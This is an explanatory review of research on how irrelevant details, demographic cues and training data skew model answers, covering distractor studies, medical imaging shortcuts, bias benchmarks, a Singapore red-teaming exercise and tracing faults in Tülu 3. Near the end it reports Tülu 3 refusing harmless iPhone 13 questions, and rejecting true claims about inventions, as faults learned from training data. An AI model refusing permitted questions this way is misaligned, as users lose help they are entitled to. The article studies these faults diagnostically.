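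The study's headline figure, a drop of about 80%, is for the weakest model, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The figure compares harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest scores, so this model's fall from 10.2 to 0.8 on one tool-use test pulled its whole average down. The losses are smaller but still large with an ordinary mean of the same 11 scores. The Llama model's mean falls by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls by 29%, compared with 38% for the harmonic mean.

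The researchers also found that a small Qwen model paid much more attention to the distractor when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. This suggests that text resembling the question draws attention away from it, but the finding is only a correlation, and Lee and colleagues note that attention to a distractor may also be part of filtering it out. Resemblance can't explain the effect of pseudo-words, which resemble nothing in the question.

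### Distractors and the length of reasoning

A model that reasons before answering may notice that some text is irrelevant. But Lee and colleagues found that more similar distractors led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy, as if the models used the extra words to examine the irrelevant text.

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, found that unrelated text made reasoning shorter. They put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad-level maths problems, with these results:

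| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

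The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared more similar distractors with less similar ones, while Rodionov and colleagues compared unrelated text with none. Unrelated text doesn't always shorten reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 on its high setting used slightly more reasoning after the nonsense, 536 tokens instead of 486.

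Most of the reasoning the model skipped was checking. On an easier set of maths problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner with the plays in front, but its reasoning after that answer shrank by 36%. To test whether the plays caused this, the researchers took reasoning that was almost finished, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time without the plays, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of them in front of the same reasoning. With the plays, it also used words such as "wait" and "but" less often.

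The shorter reasoning seems to cause part of the drop in accuracy. The researchers added a sentence telling the model to check everything again, which raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still present. When they also removed the plays at that point, accuracy reached 71.8%, close to the original 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B, however, recovered only to 69.3%. Some of the missing reasoning was unnecessary. After one unrelated exchange in the same chat, Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on GPQA but lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. In the tests that compared difficulty levels, the losses were mainly on medium and hard problems.

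The length of a model's reasoning is easier to restore than its accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a small Olmo model on examples that included irrelevant text. After this training, the model reasoned almost as long with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front of the question as without them, but its accuracy was 93.8% with the Shakespeare and 96.1% without it. Before the training, its accuracy was 91.4% with the Shakespeare and 94.5% without it, so the gap narrowed only from 3.1 points to 2.3.

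### Clauses that invite a calculation

An irrelevant detail inside a question is harder for a model to ignore than the text of a play placed before it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant clauses to school arithmetic problems to create a test called GSM-NoOp. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

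Adding an irrelevant clause to the problems lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 92.7% to 77.4%. The accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. Some weaker models improved when shown eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause, but others did not.

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes CatAttack, which adds unrelated sentences to maths problems. The researchers searched automatically for sentences that misled a cheaper model, then tried them on stronger ones. One was a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. Across three such sentences, DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, a threefold increase from a very low base. One of the three was a question about whether the answer might be around 175, which is a misleading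 hint rather than an irrelevant detail.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models learn to turn every statement into an operation because their training problems contained only necessary information. If so, this is a shortcut learned from the way people write exercises. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, provide a useful test of the idea. They made their own version of GSM-NoOp with clauses that Claude Opus 4.7 proposed and a person selected, along with two milder versions of each clause. One kept the number but used it in a neutral description, and the other had no digits. Llama 3.3-70B, reasoning step by step, scored as follows:

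| Added clause | Accuracy | Further loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | |
| Description without digits | 94.1% | 0.9 points |
| Description with a number | 89.8% | 4.3 points |
| Clause that suggests an operation | 78.0% | 11.8 points |

Extra text alone had almost no effect. Adding an unused number hurt performance somewhat, but most of the loss came from wording that suggested a calculation, so a tendency to use every number explains only part of the problem. The effects ranked in the same order in two smaller models, from the Gemma and Qwen families.

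Qu and Gomes also looked for where in the model the error arises. They took problems that Llama got right with the neutral clause and wrong with the distracting one, and copied its internal representation of the neutral version into its processing of the distracting version. Copying at any of the first 22 of its 80 layers almost completely restored the right answer. By layer 36, copying had almost no effect. In ordinary problems, the layers between these points are where the model determines which operations to perform, so the clause appears to disrupt that step rather than the reading of the question or the arithmetic.

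Doubling the output of 134 attention components that worked against the wrong plan fixed 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of randomly chosen components elsewhere. But doubling the output of components that pushed towards the wrong plan also fixed 33%. The experiment gives a good idea of where the error happens, but it doesn't isolate a mechanism that a developer could weaken to prevent it.

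The models in these tests date mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models are much steadier on average in the tests with surrounding text, and GPT-5.5 was the steadiest model without reasoning in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. But adding surrounding text is a different test from adding a tempting, irrelevant clause, so these results don't show that the problem is solved, and the old GSM-NoOp scores shouldn't be applied to current models.

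### Whether a reader may assume that everything matters

Some of these failures look less like faults given that people usually mention details for a reason. A pupil who assumes that every number in an exercise has a use will nearly always be right, and the models may be treating the details in a prompt the same way.

This is a fair reply for some questions. One GSM-NoOp problem asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60. Both o1 models answered $39, the difference in cost between the seven loaves and eight muffins left after the donation. The "if" ties the donation to the cost, so I would not call $39 absurd.

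The reply that a model may assume every detail matters is less convincing for the other problems. Small kiwis still count toward the total number of kiwis. In another problem, Liam buys supplies at stated current prices, and the question asks what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Even if it assumed that the inflation figure mattered, it should have used current prices.

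The reply also can't explain the effects of surrounding text. Nobody could mistake pseudo-words for part of a question, and Gupta and colleagues explicitly told their models to ignore the other problems. Rodionov and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's reasoning mentioned the Shakespeare only briefly and called it irrelevant, but the model still checked its work less.

Even where the assumption is reasonable, it comes from exercises, while developers use these models on emails, contracts and search results full of irrelevant details. A good answer to the donation question would make clear which reading it is based on. Testers should probably accept such an answer as correct, and exclude questions with a genuine second reading from their failure rates.

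### Hospital marks in X-rays

In medical images, an irrelevant detail often predicts the label very well, because hospitals differ in how they take pictures and how sick their patients are. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed the consequences in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, using 42,396 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did.

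They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Now take a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. Counting ties as half:

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of pneumonia images from Mount Sinai − share of other images from Mount Sinai)

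About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with only 20% of the others. A classifier could therefore reach an AUC of 0.86 (½ + ½ × (0.92 − 0.20)) just by recognising the hospital.

A network trained only to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images. Maps of the regions that influenced the network highlighted the corners, where technicians place a metal marker to show the left or right side of the body. The pneumonia classifier trained on both hospitals' images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Unfamiliar equipment and patients may account for some of that drop. In two of the five comparisons between familiar and outside hospitals, performance did not drop significantly.

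DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a more extreme case in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. Early in the pandemic, researchers often built datasets by taking images of COVID-19 patients from one collection and images of patients without the disease from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. Classifiers trained on such datasets had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources and below 0.8 on images from elsewhere.

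DeGrave and colleagues then checked which details the classifiers used. Maps of influential regions often highlighted side markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. The researchers also trained a second network to turn negative images into ones the classifier would label positive, and it altered the text markers, among other changes. Finally, they swapped markers between images, which changed the classifier's scores. This test is the most convincing because it changes one detail and leaves the lungs alone.

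### Medical questions without the picture

Large multimodal models learn from far more varied data than these classifiers did, but their high scores can still come from something other than the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) stress-tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on medical benchmarks. They first removed the images, as Asadi and colleagues did in a later experiment, and GPT-5's accuracy on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* fell from about 81% to 68%.

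Some of those questions contain enough text for a doctor to guess the diagnosis, so the researchers picked out 175 that required the image. Without the image, GPT-5 scored about 38% on these, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The researchers then replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones, and its score without the image fell to roughly the level of guessing. This suggests that the original options contained clues to the answer.

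Another test kept the question and options but replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from about 83% to 52%. A model that relied on the image should have changed its answer to match. Some of the new images may have been harder to read, but the size of the drop suggests that GPT-5 had often chosen a familiar answer based on the question's wording.

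## Biases about groups, languages and cultures

A model may also change its answer because of who a question is about or which language it is in. When that detail is irrelevant to the task, the fault resembles the reliance on X-ray markers, except that it harms particular groups of people. Training data can cause this fault in at least three ways.

The data may contain too few examples of a group or language. Suppose 98% of the questions in a training set are in English and 2% in Tamil, and the model gets 10% of the English ones and 30% of the Tamil ones wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 30% = 10.4%. Halving the errors in Tamil would lower this by only 0.3 percentage points, about as much as cutting the English error rate from 10% to 9.7%. Training that reduces average error therefore puts little pressure on the model to improve in Tamil.

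Training text may also link a group to a role or trait. A model picks up such links because they help it predict the next word. If most nurses in its documents are women, "she" is a good guess for the pronoun after "the nurse". This becomes a problem when the model applies the pattern to an individual it has no other information about. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not count every statistical difference as bias. It treats the fact that women wear skirts more often than men as merely a statistic, but calling a woman less suited to leadership than a man as a harmful stereotype.

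Finally, the labels may record past discrimination. Suppose 30% of the patients in each of two groups need a scan, and doctors ordered scans for all of these patients in the first group but only two thirds of them in the second. The records then show scans for 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. A model trained to predict the doctors' decisions could perfectly match records held back for testing and still miss a third of the patients in the second group who need a scan. More records of the same kind would not help, because their labels would have the same errors.

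Testers can look for unequal treatment with counterfactual pairs, which are prompts that differ only in a name or demographic detail. These pairs give the clearest evidence that the detail changed the answer, but they only test details that someone thought to swap. Comparing thousands of free-form outputs can reveal associations nobody thought to test for, even when no single output is objectionable. Testers can also ask people from the affected group to probe the model, because they may recognise an insult or a false claim about their community that an outsider would miss. Their findings do not show how often the fault occurs.

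### Altering a medical case

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models for bias with DAS (Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic), a red-teaming framework. The bias test has 415 multiple-choice questions. Physicians selected 304 from an earlier public dataset as the most likely to expose unequal treatment, and three licensed clinicians wrote the other 111. Each question includes a clinical note and the patient's own account, and asks about a matter such as urgency, risk or treatment. Topics include chest pain, maternity care and pain management.

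The model answers the original question five times, and its most common answer becomes the reference. An AI agent then reads the question and this answer, and makes the change to the case that it predicts will alter the model's decision. To test the effect of a patient's identity, for example, it replaces a placeholder in the note with one of 16 labels, such as "very low income patient", "Asian patient" or "unhoused patient". The model answers the altered question five times, and DAS records a bias event if the most common answer differs from the reference.

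The agent tries four kinds of alteration on every question. The table gives the average share of answers that changed.

| Alteration | What the agent does | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive-bias priming | Adds one sentence to the note, such as a senior doctor's opinion or a memorable recent case | 81.1% |
| Emotion | Rewrites the patient's account to sound angry, assertive, anxious, depressed or optimistic | 24.1% |
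| Identity | Labels the patient by ethnicity, income, education, housing, gender or sexuality | 24.0% |
| Language | Rewrites the patient's account in another language, dialect or style | 23.9% |

On average, 87% of answers changed under at least one alteration, and the figure was above 80% for every model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 were the most resistant, while QwQ-32B and Gemma 3 were among the least resistant. All the models date from 2024 or 2025. The bias test costs about $10 to run, so a developer could repeat it on a current model.

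The paper's main fairness figure, 81%, comes from the added sentences, not from changes to the patient's identity. A model that follows a department head's opinion may be too deferential, but it isn't treating one group of patients worse than another. The opinion is also a kind of evidence that a junior doctor might reasonably give some weight.

The 24% for identity is more relevant but hard to interpret, because DAS compares the altered question only with the original, not with a harmless rewording. Asking five times gives some protection against random variation but none against sensitivity to wording. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues described earlier, paraphrasing one sentence changed almost as many of DeepSeek-R1's answers as swapping the patient's gender.

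Oddly, rewriting a patient's whole account, sometimes in Chinese or Spanish, changed no more answers than inserting a label of a few words. Perhaps some questions are so finely balanced that almost any change to the text flips the answer, and both kinds of change affected these same questions. Pan and colleagues deliberately left out clinical detail so that biases could show, which would also leave many questions finely balanced.

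The 24% figure is also not the average effect of mentioning a patient's background, because the agent picks the label most likely to change the answer. A fair control would have the agent try to change the answer by choosing from 16 harmless rewordings.

### When the answer should change

DAS counts every changed answer as bias, but some changes may be medically appropriate. A doctor might keep an unhoused patient in hospital longer because recovery requires rest and clean dressings. A patient with limited English may need an interpreter before agreeing to surgery. Pan and colleagues excluded psychiatric questions from the emotion test because a depressed or anxious tone could be relevant to the diagnosis. The same reasoning applies to some identity labels.

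Like other flip rates, these figures don't show the direction of the change. DAS would record the same event whether an unhoused patient received more urgent care than the reference patient or was sent away. Many of the cases also have no agreed right answer to show which decision was better.

A more convincing test would have clinicians answer both versions of each case without seeing the model's answers. Testers could then count a change in the model's answer as a fault only where the clinicians would treat the two patients alike. This would remove the clearest false alarms. However, it would cost far more than $10, and clinicians have biases of their own.

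### Questions that a picture cannot answer

DeepBias avoids the problem of justified differences by using only questions that the evidence can't settle. It tests vision-language models, which take both images and text. Each question comes with two or three generated images of people who differ in age, race or gender, while other visual details stay the same. In one example, the model is told that the police stopped the person outside a supermarket and must say whether he committed a crime. The options are yes, no and "cannot determine", and only the last is correct. Any other answer is an ungrounded judgement about a person, which early versions of GPT-4V also made.

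Li and colleagues started with questions from BBQ, a text benchmark of social bias, and used two AI agents to make them harder. The first agent wrote 2,000 new candidate questions. The researchers then fine-tuned it to favour the kinds of questions that had led the target model to commit to an answer, and repeated the cycle once. The second agent rewrote each question three times, based on the target's previous responses. For example, it might set the question in a specific situation or ask for a comparison with other people.

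The table shows how often three models correctly chose "cannot determine" on questions about age.

| Model | Original questions | After adapting the first agent | After three rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.2% | 83.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.3% | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.6% | 82.0% | 51.3% |

The researchers also ran the process against five models at once and combined the results into a fixed benchmark of 55,204 image-question pairs. Larger commercial models did much better on it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored about 91%, down from 96.5% and 94.3% on the original questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest original score of the three, 98.9%, but fell to 79.0% on the benchmark.

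These scores do not measure unequal treatment directly. A model that answers "no" to the supermarket question for every man in the pictures treats them all alike, but DeepBias counts each answer as biased. Llama 3.2 11B chose "cannot determine" on only 19.2% of the original questions, well below the one third expected from random choice, so it may avoid that option whoever is in the picture. Comparing the share of "yes" answers between the images would help distinguish prejudice from a tendency to guess.

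Rewriting can also change what a question means. One question originally asked whether the person had difficulty learning the latest technologies. After three rewrites, it asked whether a volunteer at a technology class would expect this person to need more help than the others. A "yes" could then be a fair prediction of the volunteer's prejudice. Li and colleagues checked 1,500 of the benchmark's questions by hand and accepted 95.2%, but a reviewer who thinks this kind of rewrite preserves the original meaning would not catch the problem.

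### Longer reasoning about unexpected pairings

A stereotype might affect a model's reasoning even when the final answer is correct. Lee and Lai (2025) looked for this by counting reasoning tokens. Their study, first released as the preprint *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people press keys to sort words or faces as fast as they can. People tend to be slower when, for example, Black faces share a key with pleasant words than when White faces do.

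In the version for models, the researchers gave the model a list of names and words that stand for each category. They then told it always to link men with career and women with family, or the reverse, and asked where a name such as "Steve" belongs. Either instruction makes the answer obvious, so they measured how much reasoning the model used to reach it. They ran ten such tests, each in 20 wordings, totaling 12,920 requests per model.

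OpenAI's o3-mini used about 53% more reasoning tokens on average for pairings that went against the usual association than for pairings that matched it. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B also used more in most of the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens for the stereotypical pairings on race and gender. It often recognised the test, and the abbreviation "IAT" (Implicit Association Test) appeared in about 16% of its reasoning texts.

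The models also refused different kinds of pairings. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals were for pairings that went against a stereotype, while about 84% of Claude's were for pairings that matched one. Nearly all the refusals came from the tests that paired Black and White Americans' names with pleasant and unpleasant words. The main comparison excludes refusals.

In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) argues that testers who check only outputs can't tell what produced them. Token counts add information, but they don't identify a prejudice either. All five models also used more tokens to link insects with pleasant words than to link flowers with them, so some of the extra reasoning may be needed for any unusual instruction. Lee and Lai found that the content of the reasoning, where available, did not readily explain the differences. Their test also doesn't show that longer reasoning leads to worse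 treatment of anyone.

An analysis of the human test also weakens the case for calling the token counts a counterpart of implicit bias, though it doesn't affect the counts themselves. *New study challenges the core assumption…* (Dolan, 2026) describes the analysis, which covered 109,000 sessions and suggests that people's scores depend more on a conscious effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice.

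Extra reasoning may even reduce bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models gave less stereotyped word associations when they reasoned first. The two results are compatible because one study measured the amount of reasoning and the other measured the answers.

### Stereotypes across 650,000 stories

A model that makes a large share of its Jewish characters bankers is repeating a stereotype. A single story about a Jewish banker is not a fault, so detecting the stereotype requires comparing many stories. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview, and left the other details to the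 model.

There were 79 possible values for the fixed attribute, so each model wrote 79 × 36 = 2,844 stories per language. Three language models then extracted a profile of each main character, covering 19 attributes. For each pair of attributes, the researchers calculated the lift:

lift = share of characters with trait *b* among those with attribute *a* / share of characters with trait *b* overall

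If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 20% of the Jewish ones did, the lift would be 4. Le Jeune and colleagues kept pairs that had a lift of at least 2 and passed a statistical test corrected for the large number of comparisons. This left 1,580 different associations across all the models and languages.

The researchers had 247 people in the UK judge which associations were harmful. Each person rated 50 pairs on a five-point scale, with about eight ratings per pair. An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. By this standard, every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with about 200 harmless ones. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance.

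Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and good results on older bias tests did not predict stories free of harmful associations. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, one such test, where the model only has to avoid choosing a stereotyped answer. Telling models not to use stereotypes tended to reduce harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

The study is much stronger evidence that many models produce these stereotypes than of how often users would encounter them. A trait that rises from 1% to 2% of characters has the same lift as one that rises from 30% to 60%. The prompts also specify an attribute that an ordinary request for a story might not mention.

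### How the language changes the stereotype

The associations varied with the language of the prompt. In about half of the cases where a model produced a harmful association, it did so in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, the models often portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated. The models linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages that the researchers associate with developing countries. Some stereotypes, including one that linked poverty with disability, appeared in every language.

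Small samples may explain part of this variation. Each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute value in each language, so an association could pass the statistical test in Dutch and narrowly miss it in French. But chance would not explain why French, Italian and Dutch shared so many harmful associations, and this grouping held up when the researchers resampled the data. Testing only in English would miss some of the faults.

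Le Jeune and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of harmful associations in a language and the amount of training text available in that language. A shortage of text can make a model less accurate in a language, but it apparently doesn't determine how stereotyped the model's stories are. The content of the text, or of later training, probably matters more.

### Singapore's public exercise

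Recognising some insults takes local knowledge that a translated test does not supply. So in late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a public exercise with Humane Intelligence, a US organisation. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, no single party could test models across all the languages and cultures involved.

Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that in November and December, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested four large language models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. The countries included China, South Korea, Vietnam, Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia. The University of Tokyo (2024) describes a group of six from Japan, drawn from two universities, a research centre for language models, the national AI safety institute and a deep-learning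 association.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* includes the instructions for the participants, who tried to get biased answers, and the separate instructions for the annotators. Publishing them follows the advice of Feffer, Qian and colleagues and lets anyone repeating the exercise ask people to look for the same things.

The testers obtained racially and culturally offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*. The exercise also covered gender, age, language and socio-economic status. The organisers published the evaluation report in February 2025 to draw developers' attention to these biases.

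The exercise showed that the faults existed in languages that most tests neglect. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next round, a smaller event in which just over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI applications leak data. That round did not check whether the earlier faults had been reduced.

### Who decides what is harmful

The raters in StereoTales all lived in the UK, and about 90% were White. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country because people with opposing views of a stereotype give polarised ratings that are hard to combine. This gives a consistent standard, but a stereotype that only readers in India or Ukraine would recognise may be rated harmless. They therefore describe their counts of harmful associations as lower bounds, especially outside English.

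Raters genuinely disagree about which associations are offensive, so recruiting them from more countries would not produce one correct answer. Reporting each group's ratings separately would be more informative than reporting a combined median, which can hide that a minority finds an association deeply offensive. Developers would still have to decide whose objections to act on.

The difficulty remains when language models do the rating. Le Jeune and colleagues gave all 23 models the same rating task, and the models' average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with people's. The models rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and those about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful. Education, employment and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations in the stories, so an LLM judge would be least sensitive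 to some of the most common kinds of harmful association.

### Why a biased output does not identify the biased data

If a model recommends fewer scans for one group of patients, the cause could be too few examples of that group in the training data, stereotyped text, or records of unfair decisions. A swap test, which changes only the patient's group, would give the same result in each case, but each cause needs a different fix. For example, collecting more hospital records would help if examples were scarce, but it would not correct the unfair decisions in those records.

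A stereotype that seems to be about one group may actually be about another. In StereoTales, English prompts produced more harmful associations about Christian characters than prompts in languages spoken where Christians are a minority. The researchers think this is because the models, when prompted in English, often portrayed these characters as working-class Latin American immigrants. If so, a developer who searched the training data for hostile text about Christianity might find nothing relevant.

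A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. This suggests a common origin, but the developers train on overlapping text and also use similar post-training methods, so the result doesn't show which is responsible.

Post-training can also create a bias opposite to the one in the pre-training text. *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down* (Maier, 2026) describes seven experiments by Fulgu and Capraro in which GPT models attributed phrases with masculine cues to female authors. The models also judged violence against women as much less acceptable than comparable violence against men. Fulgu and Capraro suspect that fine-tuning intended to make the models more inclusive caused these biases. If they are right, searching the pre-training text would not reveal the source.

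## Tracing a failure to the training data

A developer who misjudges the cause of a fault can change something harmless and leave the fault in place. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where this nearly happened. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Months later, staff noticed that the word was concentrated in responses from the "Nerdy" personality, a playful style that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

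OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never launched with it, used "goblin" and "gremlin" even more than GPT-5.4 did. The habit began in reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs containing either word than to other outputs for the same problem. As the words became more common under the Nerdy instructions, their use without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion. Staff also found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which can include text written by earlier models, and retiring the personality did not remove those examples.

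OpenAI could work this out because it had the reward scores, the outputs from training and the fine-tuning data. Outside testers have none of these for most commercial models. Murray and colleagues therefore traced failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public.

### How TURF works

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) starts from one bad response and looks for the feature of the prompt that triggered it. For example, a user might ask for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code, and get a long answer with code.

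The preparation happens once per dataset. A language model describes every training prompt in ten short phrases and every response in ten more. Tülu 3 has about 940,000 examples, so its prompts alone produce about 9.4 million phrases. An embedding model converts each phrase into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorts the prompt phrases into 25,000 groups, putting "informal tone" and "casual register" together. Murray and colleagues found that embedding whole prompts worked less well because it mixed up a prompt's topic with its style.

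TURF then handles each failure in four steps:

1. One LLM judge describes the bad response in ten phrases without seeing the rubric. Another judge, which has the rubric, picks the three phrases most responsible for the failure. A single judge with access to both tended to write things like "didn't follow instructions", which is no help in a search.
2. For each chosen phrase, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar phrases from the training responses.
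3. It looks up the prompts that led to those responses and counts how often each group of prompt phrases appears.
4. It describes the failing prompt in ten phrases, matches each to its nearest group, and reports the phrase whose group has the highest count.

In the mergesort case, mentioning a programming concept scored 847 out of 1,000, while a prompt in Korean scored 3. Training examples with code in the response nearly always had a programming concept in the prompt, and the model seems to have followed that cue instead of the instruction.

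The count ignores how common a feature is overall, so a feature present in 60% of all training prompts would score around 600 alongside almost any behaviour. Dividing by the feature's overall share, as Le Jeune and colleagues did with the lift, would correct for this. TURF can also attribute a behaviour only to features included in the ten phrases, so it might miss an odd line break.

### Faults traced in Tülu 3

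Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. TURF matched the code to "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" with a count of 831. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset, whose prompts evidently favor long words.

Tülu 3 also sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models, including Claude. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts teach the model about its own identity, so the count was just 212. That is close to the maximum possible, so a low count can still point to the right cause.

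Some failures can be traced to the training data without special tools. Tülu 3 refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search found several training examples in which the response was a refusal to give technical details of that phone. The examples were presumably meant to teach discretion about confidential products, but the model learned to refuse questions that named the phone. Other training examples were bad. In one, a parent wanted to encourage a child to read, and the response was a short story titled "Alex's Literary Adventure". Tülu 3 gave similar literary replies to about 8% of such simple questions.

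Two of the learned cues also lowered scores on benchmarks. The first is LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. One maths dataset, which makes up 6.8% of the fine-tuning data, has LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. About 65% of its responses solve the problem with sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these responses it has to invent the results. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions without changing their meaning, use of sympy rose by 50% and accuracy fell, because the invented results were often wrong.

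The other cue came from data-extraction tasks, whose prompts have headings such as "Context:" and ask for answers like "YES". Murray and colleagues gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The layout had little effect on Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, so it probably didn't simply make the questions harder.

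### Retraining to check the cause

Formal words are correlated with code in the training data and in the model's behaviour, but something else about the coding prompts might be causing the fault. To find out, researchers can change the suspected examples, retrain the model and check whether the fault changes too.

Murray and colleagues first traced a harmless behaviour in Tülu 3, which tends to end its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples show the pattern, and the phrase follows 93% of the two-part problems. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the fine-tuning data, the retrained model never used it, which rules out pre-training as the source. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, the model used it at intermediate rates.

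The more important experiment concerned coconot, a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to disagree with users when they are wrong. Around 250 of them ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and are paired with responses that correct the user. From these examples, Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that Franklin had not invented it.

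The researchers trained several models with different numbers of these rejections and of correctly answered questions about real inventions. Using fewer rejections reduced the error, and so did adding questions about real inventions. All of the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so a model could learn to disagree without making the error as often.

Leaving out the rest of coconot also made the model less likely to reject true claims. The 250 examples therefore caused only part of the fault. The rest of coconot taught the model to contradict claims more generally, which strengthened the effect of those examples. Someone who checked each dataset separately would miss this interaction.

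These experiments are the paper's best evidence that fine-tuning data causes such faults, but they cover only two of the cases. The retrained models also did not go through the full reinforcement learning that Tülu 3 received, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a finished model.

### Which stage of training is responsible

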